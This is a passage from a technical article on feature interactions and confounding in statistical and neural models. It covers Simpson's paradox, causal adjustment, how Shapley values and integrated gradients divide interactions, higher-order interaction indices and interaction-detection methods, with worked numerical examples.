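| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84.0%) | 780 of 1,000 (78.0%) | −6.0 points |

Women have a higher admission rate than men in each faculty but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants. This is a true Simpson reversal. There is also an interaction on the probability scale, since women's advantage is more than twice as large in faculty B.

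A model that uses only sex estimates that women have a disadvantage of 6 points. An additive model that uses sex and faculty, fitted by least squares, estimates an advantage of 7.2 points in both faculties. The sign is now right, but the model uses a single number for two different effects, so it understates the advantage in faculty B by almost half. A model with an interaction gives the correct advantages of 13.3 points in faculty B and 6.0 in the other.

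The 7.2 is a weighted average. Least squares gives the most weight to large faculties with a balanced mix of men and women, because these provide the most information about the difference between the sexes. Faculty A has four times as many applicants as faculty B but gets about five times the weight. Weighting by the number of applicants alone would give 7.5.

The three examples can be compared directly. The figures for Simpson's patients and for Berkeley are differences in percentage points.

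| | One feature at a time | Joint additive model | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's patients (correlation only) | 0 | +4.4 | +4.4 and +4.4 |
| y = x₁x₂ (interaction only) | 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Simplified Berkeley (both) | −6.0 | +7.2 | +6.0 and +13.3 |

Analysing one feature at a time mixes that feature's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. A joint additive model removes this error for the features it includes. If a feature's effect differs between two groups, the model ignores this interaction and estimates a weighted average of the two conditional effects. The weights are never negative, so the average lies between the two effects and cannot reverse the sign of both.

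That guarantee covers only a single grouping feature. With two, ignoring an interaction between them can cause a reversal. Suppose there are two medical conditions, and patients are equally likely to have neither, both, only the first or only the second. Having exactly one condition lowers a patient's health score by 6 points, while having both or neither has no effect. A drug raises every patient's score by 2 points. Doctors give it to 80% of the patients with exactly one condition and to 20% of the rest. If the baseline score is 10, treated patients average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2, and untreated patients average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8.

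The drug appears to do harm, with an effect of −1.6 instead of +2. An additive model that includes both conditions gives the same wrong estimate, because neither condition alone is correlated with the drug or the score. Adding an interaction between the two conditions corrects it. The claim of Zhou and colleagues fully holds here, since an undetected interaction reverses the apparent influence of a feature. But the interaction is between two other features, and it reverses the drug's apparent effect only because their combination is correlated with the drug.

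### One network for each feature

Ignoring correlation can also make neural networks less accurate. Di Cecco trained networks to predict house values in 20,433 Californian districts from eight features, including income, location and average number of rooms. In one version, called stacking, a separate network learned to predict the value from each feature alone, and a linear combination of the eight outputs gave the final prediction. Its mean squared error on new data was 0.499, barely better than linear regression's. For comparison, the variance of the house values was about 1.3.

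Fitting the one-feature networks jointly worked much better. A neural additive model, which trains all the networks at once to make their sum accurate, had an error of 0.388. Backfitting, an older method, had an error of 0.380. It goes through the features in turn and refits each network to what remains of the house value after subtracting the other networks' predictions. Di Cecco repeated this cycle 40 times. The error started near that of the stacked networks and fell below the neural additive model's after about 20 cycles.

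All three models are sums of one-feature functions and contain no interactions, so interactions cannot explain the difference between them. The stacked networks go wrong because each one learns a marginal effect. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. A network trained only on x₁ learns the slope 1.8, because a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. The network for x₂ learns the same slope, so adding their outputs counts the shared part twice.

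In this simple example, stacking can correct the outputs by multiplying both by 1/1.8. In general it cannot, because a weight can stretch, shrink or flip a curve but cannot otherwise change its shape. Di Cecco found large negative weights in the housing model, a sign that the final step was subtracting some of the overlap. The error of 0.499 suggests that this correction was only partial.

Interactions mattered on this dataset too. A dense network, which can use them, reduced the error further to 0.282. Joint fitting reduced the error by about 0.12 compared with separate fitting, and allowing interactions reduced it by about another 0.10.

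### Which features should be held fixed?

Joint fitting gives conditional effects, but these are not always the effects one wants to know. Pearl shows that the same numbers can support opposite decisions. In his table of drug patients, the overall recovery rate is higher with the drug, but the rate within each sex is higher without it. The drug does not change a patient's sex, so the right comparison holds sex fixed. The table has equal numbers of men and women, so the recovery rate would be (60% + 20%)/2 = 40% if everyone took the drug and (70% + 30%)/2 = 50% if no one did, which means the drug is harmful.

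Now suppose that the two groups are patients whose blood pressure was low or high after treatment, and that the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with similar blood pressure would leave out this benefit. If nothing else affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, the combined figures are the right ones to use, and the drug helps. The data are identical in both situations, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

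Pearl's general rule is the back-door criterion, which uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To estimate the total effect of a treatment, one should hold fixed a set of features that meets two conditions:

1. No feature in the set is an effect of the treatment.
2. The set blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment.

Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path that runs through it, but holding a common effect fixed can create an association between causes that were independent. For example, two independent coin tosses become dependent once we learn that at least one came up tails, because a head on one coin then implies a tail on the other. Adjusting for everything measured before the treatment can therefore introduce bias, since an early measurement may be a common effect of two hidden causes, one of which influences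 the treatment and the other the outcome.

An example from epidemiology shows how hard it can be to choose what to adjust for. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated data on 1,000 men to study whether low birth weight leads to high blood pressure in adulthood. High blood pressure was less common among men with low birth weight (27.2%) than among those with high birth weight (36.2%). But among men who now weighed 90 kg or less, it was slightly more common in those with low birth weight (23.1% against 19.9%), and the same was true among heavier men (56.9% against 55.0%). If birth weight influences blood pressure partly through adult weight, adjusting for adult weight removes part of the effect. If an unmeasured factor influences both birth weight and adult weight, and birth weight has no effect on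 adult weight, the adjustment is needed. Both accounts fit the correlations equally well. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, replied that the central problem is therefore choosing what to adjust for, and that it is dangerous to rely on statistical criteria to make that choice.

This matters for neural networks because they usually take every available feature as input, whatever its place in the causal diagram. Contraceptive pills, for example, can promote blood clots through their chemistry, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots. A model that includes pregnancy as a feature would assign to the pills only the effect that does not pass through pregnancy. Whether that is the relevant effect depends on the question. In the Berkeley case, holding the department fixed is appropriate for finding out whether admissions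 committees favoured men, but it leaves out any effect of sex on where people apply. Estimating an interaction term accurately does not settle which effect is relevant. This problem does not arise in the same way for someone who only wants to know how a network's output responds to a feature, since they can change that input directly and leave the others alone.

Pearl also uses causality to explain why the paradox surprises people. He proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. So a drug that harms both men and women cannot help people in general. In his view, people are right to think this impossible, but they mistake an association for the effect of an action.

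Critics dispute whether this explanation covers every case. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe two bags of marbles. In each bag, the big marbles are more often red than the small ones, but the reverse is true when the bags are combined. This reversal is also surprising, even though it involves no causes. In their survey, only 12% of students recognised that the inequalities within two groups do not determine the inequality in the combined group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey shows that people make an error but does not identify the reasoning behind it.

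Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, regard the marbles as a valid but weak counterexample, because the case depends on strong accidental associations that are rare in practice. They see a greater problem for Pearl in reversals that call for a causal explanation but do not come from confounding. Such reversals can arise by chance in small samples, as when random genetic drift affects a population, or from poorly chosen aggregate variables or individuals who influence one another. In these cases, adding the right feature to the model may not be enough, because the problem is in the sample, the definition of the variables or the assumption that individuals are independent.

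## What do saliency maps and attribution scores say about interactions?

Attribution scores usually describe a single output, such as the price a model predicts for one house. A method that gives each feature one score has to include the effect of every interaction in those scores, and it can then be impossible to tell from the scores that any features interacted.

### Three common scores

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient saliency, the simplest method, to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a given class. A pixel's score is the absolute value of its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out that the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

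*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the feature's total change.

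Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, is a widely used version.

Let x be the input, x′ the baseline, p the number of features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present. The scores for feature i, and the questions they address, are:

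- **Gradient saliency:** |∂f/∂xᵢ| at x. How strongly does the output respond to a tiny change in this feature?
- **Integrated gradients:** (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. How much of the change in output comes through this feature as all the features move steadily from baseline to input?
- **Shapley value:** Σ |S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i. How much does introducing this feature change the output, on average over all orders?

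Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved that it is unique under four different sets of conditions (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023).

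Shapley values also require deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. An absent feature can be set to its baseline value. The interventional approach instead replaces it with values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the other features. The observational approach averages only over cases that match the features still present. The interventional and observational approaches agree when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the observational approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes.

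### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes the effect of a very small change to the input, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline. Even a global attribution explains the model's output for a single input, not the model as a whole. Gradient saliency is local, while integrated gradients and Shapley values are global.

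Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The local scores are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better placed in the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the global scores against a baseline of zero are $105,000 and $10,000. This reverses the ranking but is also correct, because most of the final capital comes from the first investment.

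In a linear model, multiplying a local score by the change in the feature gives a global score. This can fail in a nonlinear model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) therefore recommends against comparing local methods with global ones.

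### Two functions with the same scores

Consider the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Only the product has an interaction.

The integrated gradients score of x₁ here is the average gradient with respect to x₁ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the product x₁x₂, that gradient is x₂, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line, so x₁ gets 1/2. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, the gradient is 1/2 everywhere, so x₁ again gets 1/2.

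A Shapley value averages the change an input makes over every order in which the inputs can be switched from 0 to 1. For the product x₁x₂, switching x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and switching it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so x₁ scores 1/2. For (x₁ + x₂)/2, switching x₁ adds 1/2 in either order, so it also scores 1/2. Both functions are symmetric, so x₂ gets the same scores as x₁.

| | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
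|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after setting x₁ to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether removing x₁ would eliminate the whole output or half of it. In a loan application, for example, the scores could be the same whether each of two conditions earns half the points or the applicant must meet both to earn any.

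At (1, 1), the gradients of the product x₁x₂ are both 1, while those of the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 are both 1/2. But the additive function x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same value and gradients as the product at that point, so these can't show whether the features interact. The two functions do differ when both features are set to 0, where the product is 0 and the additive function is −1.

An interaction can also cancel a feature's score. At (1, 1), the function x₁ − 2x₁x₂ equals −1. By itself x₁ contributes 1, and its half of the interaction is −1, so both integrated gradients and Shapley values give x₁ a score of 0. Yet setting x₁ to 0 raises the output from −1 to 0.

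### Shapley values as shares of ANOVA terms

The product's scores follow a general rule. Suppose the features are independent, and let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are fixed at their actual values. Averaging over a feature outside S zeroes every functional ANOVA term that uses it, so v(S) is the sum of the terms whose features are all in S.

Now introduce the features in a random order. An interaction among three features contributes nothing while any of them is missing, and its full value appears when the last one arrives. The Shapley value credits that value to the last arrival. Each of the three is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets a third. The same reasoning applies to every term:

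φᵢ = Σ fᵤ(xᵤ)/|u|, summed over all sets u that contain i

A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each pairwise interaction that involves it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), the ANOVA decomposition of x₁x₂ has a constant of 1/4, two main effects of 1/4 and an interaction of 1/4. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The two add up to 3/4, which is the output minus its average.

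Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the equal division does not depend on ANOVA. Each definition of a feature's absence that meets a mild condition leads to its own decomposition of the model, and the Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it. With a baseline of zero, for instance, the product x₁x₂ has no main effects, so its whole output is an interaction and each feature gets half. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values cannot be used to tell whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions.

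Integrated gradients also divides interactions, but not always equally. With a baseline of zero, it gives x₁ a third of x₁x₂² and x₂ two thirds, in proportion to the exponents. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), it gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all the way from the baseline, whereas Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

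In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object to dividing an interaction equally when the scores are meant to explain a change, such as what a rejected loan applicant would need to do differently. They argue that if an interaction takes effect only after one feature has moved, that feature deserves more of the credit. Their method breaks each feature's change into small steps and calculates Shapley values for the steps. With a single step it gives the ordinary Shapley value, and as the steps get smaller it approaches integrated gradients. On a German credit dataset, the new division changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it still gives each feature half, as every symmetric rule does.

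### What the scores cannot predict

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. If the models come from a moderately rich class, as neural networks easily do, using these scores to infer how a model behaves near an input is no better than random guessing in the worst case.

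Even for a model with one feature, an attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) rise as 3x until x = 1/2 and then fall as 2 − x. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But a small increase in x from the input raises f and lowers g. If a user who sees a score of 1 guesses "raises" with probability q, the guess is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g. Averaged over the two functions, the user is right half the time, the same as with a coin toss.

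This failure differs from the one in the two-function example because neither function here has an interaction. The score depends on the whole change from the baseline to the input, and a flexible model can bend anywhere in between, so the score may be wrong about the effect of a small change. In an additive model, a complete and linear score still correctly predicts the effect of resetting a feature to its baseline value, however much the curve bends. Interactions make the score unreliable for resets too.

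The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be useful for some trained networks, but good results on those networks need not carry over to others. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient succeeds where the complete methods fail if the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood. They mainly advise defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than more elaborate attribution methods. In the two-function example, a single run at (0, 1) would distinguish the two functions.

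Interactions can also make attributions depend on the choice of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models on cases they classified the same way, a stricter condition than equal accuracy. The rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. SHAP scores agreed much more closely between two tree-based models than between a tree-based model and a linear one. Both kinds of model rated one defendant high-risk, but prior convictions had the largest score in the tree-based model, while age had the largest in the linear one.

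Two models can classify every input the same way and still have different Shapley values. For example, suppose one model is the logical "and" of two binary features, the other is 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.4, and both classify a case as positive if the output is above 0.5. They agree on all four possible inputs. If these inputs are equally common, the Shapley values at (1, 0) are 1/8 and −3/8 for "and", but 0.3 and −0.25 for the linear model. The most important feature is therefore x₂ for "and" and x₁ for the linear model. The values differ because they are calculated from the models' outputs before the threshold is applied.

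Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap in agreement between tree-based and linear models does not vanish with more data if the process behind the data contains an interaction. The further claim that additive data would close the gap seems too strong. An outcome that depends on x₁² involves no interaction, but a tree can learn the curve and a linear model cannot, so their attribution scores could still differ.

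Correlated features cause another kind of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A complete ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. Attribution methods can also disagree about a single model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline and other choices along with the scores.

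### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An obvious fix is to score groups of features as well as single ones. An interaction index of order two scores every feature and every pair. It can distinguish x₁x₂ from (x₁ + x₂)/2 because, with a baseline of zero, the pair scores 1 in the product and 0 in the average. The difficulty returns when the model has interactions among more features than the order of the index. The index still has to assign their effects to the features and groups it does score, and the four main indices do this differently.

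The Shapley interaction index treats a pair of features as a single block. It adds the block and the remaining features in random order, and averages the pair's four-corner difference given the features added before it. Its weakness is that the scores of features and pairs generally do not add up to the output.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct this. They keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups, those with n features, and adjust the scores of smaller groups so that the total is right. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and give the complete decomposition of the model when n equals the number of features.

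*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) puts the individual features in random order and calculates a pair's four-corner difference using only the features that come before both members of the pair. Groups smaller than the chosen maximum size get only their own effect, measured from the baseline. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series, in which the lower terms are exact and the last one includes the remainder.

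*Faith-Shap* (2022) gives scores to individual features and pairs of features. For any subset of the features, the scores of the features and pairs inside it add up to an estimate of the model's output when only that subset is present. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that make these estimates as close as possible to the true outputs, with an exact match when all the features are present or all are absent. It is the only index of this kind that satisfies natural extensions of the usual Shapley conditions.

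The product x₁x₂x₃x₄, evaluated at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, shows the differences. Its only term is a four-way interaction with a value of 1, which an index of order two has to divide among the four features and their six pairs.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
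| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

Each method's pair score depends on how it adds the features. A pair matters only if the other two features are already present. A pair added as a single block is the last of three additions with probability 1/3, while two features shuffled separately are the last two of four with probability 1/6.

No feature ever lowers this product; the negative scores offset pair scores that add up to more than 1. Shapley-Taylor has no negative scores here, but its scores predict the output less accurately when a feature is missing. If any one of the four is missing, the true output is 0, but the scores of the remaining features and their pairs sum to 0.5 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.3 for Faith-Shap. Neither index can show that the interaction involves all four features.

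Raising the order solves this in principle, but the number of groups and the amount of data needed both grow quickly. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimates on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several features only jointly. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an unreasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that did not exist.

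### Attributions of attributions

Another way to find interactions is to apply attribution twice. The score of x₁ can depend on all the features, so we can measure how much each one contributed to it. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) does this with integrated gradients and allows any number of repetitions. At second order, its method matches the earlier integrated Hessians method. In an additive model, no feature contributes to another feature's score, so all the cross terms are zero.

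On the two-function example, this only partly works. In the product, the score of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, and applying integrated gradients to that score gives 1/4 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂. In (x₁ + x₂)/2, the score of x₁ is x₁/2, and x₂ contributes nothing to it. The contribution of x₂ to x₁'s score, called the cross term, is therefore non-zero only in the product, which reveals the interaction. But the product's two cross terms add up to only 1/2, although its whole output of 1 is an interaction. The other half is wrongly counted as the features' separate effects.

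Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage and propose a way to avoid it. To find the influence of feature j on the score of feature i, they keep i present, recalculate its score with different subsets of the other features present, and take the Shapley value of j across those scores. Feature i's separate effect is its score when all the other features are absent. The influences of the other features and this separate effect add up to i's original score, whichever attribution method produced it.

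Their example is x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. Write I for the interaction x₁x₂².

| Method | Separate effect of x₁ | Separate effect of x₂ | Influence of x₂ on the score of x₁ | Influence of x₁ on the score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 2I/9 | 2I/9 |
| New method with integrated gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 |
| New method with Shapley values | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 |

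Integrated Hessians gives x₂ a separate effect of 4I/9, although x₂ does nothing when x₁ is zero. The new method removes this error. Baniecki and colleagues prove that when the method starts from Shapley values, the two influences between a pair of features add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. They also applied it to a small transformer that adds integers. A minus sign should have no effect there until one knows the number after it, but Integrated Hessians gave it a separate effect.

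The method is directional because x₁ can influence x₂'s score more than x₂ influences x₁'s, but this direction is not causal. It comes from the attribution method's rule for dividing the interaction between the features. For the same function, the two influences are equal when the starting scores are Shapley values and unequal when they are integrated gradients.

### Substitutes and switches

Even a correct interaction score doesn't show how the features act together. For example, if all four inputs of two binary features are equally common, the logical "or" at (1, 1) and the logical "and" at (1, 0) can have the same interaction score. In the "or", the features are substitutes, because either one alone would make the output 1, whereas in the "and", x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0.

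| | "Or" at (1, 1) | "And" at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Interaction | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Effect of x₁ alone, with x₂ random | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Effect of x₁ with x₂ at its actual value | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of x₂ alone, with x₁ random | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Only the last row differs. In the "or", x₂ raises the output by itself, which makes x₁ unnecessary. In the "and", x₂ lowers the output, and nothing replaces the lost effect of x₁.

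*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (by Sejong Oh) uses this comparison to label each feature. It measures the feature's effect alone, its effect in the actual context, and the effect of all the other features without it. If the context weakens a feature's effect, the feature is redundant when the other features make up for at least half of the loss, and gated when they make up for less. The remaining labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed.

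In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while the labels identified them with 74–76% accuracy. The same rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley interaction values, so the gain comes from the extra comparison, not a better measure of interaction. On real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. A feature's label does not show which other feature it interacts with, so finding that feature requires a further search over pairs. The labels also depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts as relevant.

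### When attribution is enough

Many users do not need to know about interactions. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and an engineer may want to check whether a classifier relied on the background of a photograph. A global attribution is a reasonable summary for these purposes, as long as nobody uses it to predict the effect of changing a feature.

Attribution is also easy to apply. Shapley values require only the ability to run the model, so they work on both trees and neural networks. The number of runs needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, but they can be approximated. Integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations are enough. Attribution also gives fewer scores to read, since an image with 784 pixels has 784 attribution scores but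 306,936 pairs of pixels.

Comparing attributions across many inputs can reveal some interactions that a single attribution does not show. In an additive model, a feature's interventional Shapley value depends only on the value of that feature. If two people of the same age have different Shapley values for age, then age must interact with another feature. A plot of the Shapley values against age would show points scattered around a curve, but the scatter alone would not identify the other feature.

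When a model has no interactions, the scores describe it exactly. Such a model adds up one learned curve, called a shape function, for each feature. With the interventional approach, introducing a feature always changes the output by its centred shape function (the function's value at that point minus its average), whichever features are already present. The order therefore doesn't matter, and the Shapley value equals the centred shape function even if the features are correlated. This is the simplest case of Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem, which requires independent features for the observational approach. Integrated gradients gives the change in the shape function from the baseline to the input.

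The theorem extends to interactions. If a model has none above order n, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all recover its terms exactly, and so agree. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the simplest case on an additive model trained on American census data about travel. For the feature they plotted, scores from the standard approximation of SHAP lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. Exact recovery isn't guaranteed for a dense network, because nothing in its design limits the order of its interactions.

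## How are interactions found in a network not built to show them?

A model with 30 features has more than a billion possible interactions, one for every set of two or more features. The connections in a dense network don't rule out any of them. The interaction indices in the previous section score groups of features for one prediction at a time. To find interactions in the network as a whole, researchers can read its weights, measure how far its outputs depart from a sum, or fit a simpler model to it.

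### Reading the weights

Neural Interaction Detection, by Tsang and colleagues, finds interactions using only the weights of a trained network. It relies on their proof that features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. The method takes an ordinary feedforward network, trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and produces a ranked list of interactions of any order.

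At each first-layer unit, the strength of an interaction among a set of features is

strength = (influence of the unit) × (smallest absolute weight among the features in the set)

Each path from a unit to the output has a product, found by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along it, and the unit's influence is the sum of these products. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.1 on x₁, x₂ and x₃. It feeds two second-layer units with weights 0.5 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 2 and 1. Its influence is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

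| Set of features | Smallest absolute weight | Strength | Candidate at this unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |

To avoid an exponential search (last column), the algorithm sorts the features at each unit by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on, which gives p − 1 candidate sets per unit. If the same set is a candidate at several units, the algorithm adds up its strengths across those units. It can then drop any set that ranks below a larger set containing it. A simpler version, for studying only pairs, scores every pair at every unit.

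The smallest weight is a sensible measure because a unit that gives one of two features zero weight cannot make them interact, yet an ordinary average would still give that pair a positive score. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one. They also approximated the ReLU unit max(0, ax₁ + bx₂) by a quadratic function, with both features between −1 and 1. The coefficient of x₁x₂ was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of |a| and |b|.

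The influence is only an upper bound on how strongly the unit affects the output. In the example, the two paths have opposite signs and cancel completely when both second-layer units are active, yet the influence is 2. The formula also leaves out the unit's bias. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10) always equals x₁ + x₂ + 10 and is therefore additive, but it gets the same score as a unit with the same weights that bends within that range.

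A ranking needs a cutoff to separate the real interactions from the rest. To choose one, Tsang and colleagues train an additive model with a small network for each feature and another for each of the top K interactions. They increase K until the error on held-out data stops falling. In their experiments, they stopped once the additive model predicted as well as the original network.

### Main effects that look like interactions

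An ordinary network has no separate part for main effects. It may build a curve for x₁ from hidden units that also take x₂ as input, with the unwanted parts cancelling in later layers. An interaction inferred from the weights may then be barely present in the function. To prevent this, Tsang and colleagues add a small side network for each feature and sum its output with that of the main network. The penalty applies only to the main network, so training tends to put main effects in the side networks.

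The tests of both versions used ten invented functions of ten features, with 30,000 data points for each. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of features that interact ranks above a randomly chosen pair that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test function | AUC without side networks | AUC with side networks |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.79 | 0.85 |
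| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| Sixth | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The plain network turned main effects in the second and fourth functions into false interactions. The sixth function contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which is close to a sum of three separate parabolas. The side networks learned the parabolas, so the main network captured little of the true interaction. Side networks therefore reduce false interactions but can hide real ones that resemble main effects.

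Additive Groves was the best of the older methods, with an average of 0.87. It compares tree models that can use a given interaction with models that cannot, and takes far longer to run. Two-way ANOVA averaged 0.72. Neural Interaction Detection also worked well with many features. Its AUC was 0.984 in a test with 1,000 features, where 950 of the 499,500 pairs interacted.

Real data comes with no list of true interactions, so Tsang and colleagues measured how much the detected ones improved prediction. For Californian house prices, two pairwise interactions closed 99% of the gap between a purely additive model and the network. The strongest was between latitude and longitude. For hourly bicycle rentals, closing the gap took 12 interactions with an average of 4.7 features each. For recognising letters from 16 features, the method found a single interaction among all 16. That may be accurate,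 but it explains little because it doesn't divide the features into smaller groups.

Tsang and colleagues report that the method often mistakes linked pairwise interactions, such as those in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for a single higher-order interaction. Correlated features can also make it miss interactions or find false ones.

The method also looks for interactions only in the first hidden layer, so it can miss an interaction between two features that feed separate first-layer units and meet in a later layer. Searching later layers would not be a simple fix. Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, trained a network on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and found that it tended to keep the two pairs apart in the first layer but mix them in the second.

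### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, needs only a model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. It uses partial dependence, which is the average output when one fixes some features at chosen values and takes the others from the data. Let Fⱼ and Fₖ be the partial dependence on each of two features, and Fⱼₖ the partial dependence on both, all shifted to have mean zero. If the features do not interact, Fⱼₖ = Fⱼ + Fₖ. The statistic measures the departure from this, summed over the data points:

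H²ⱼₖ = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

The result is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For the model x₁x₂, with independent features between 0 and 1, this fraction is 1/7, the same as the interaction's share of the variance in functional ANOVA.

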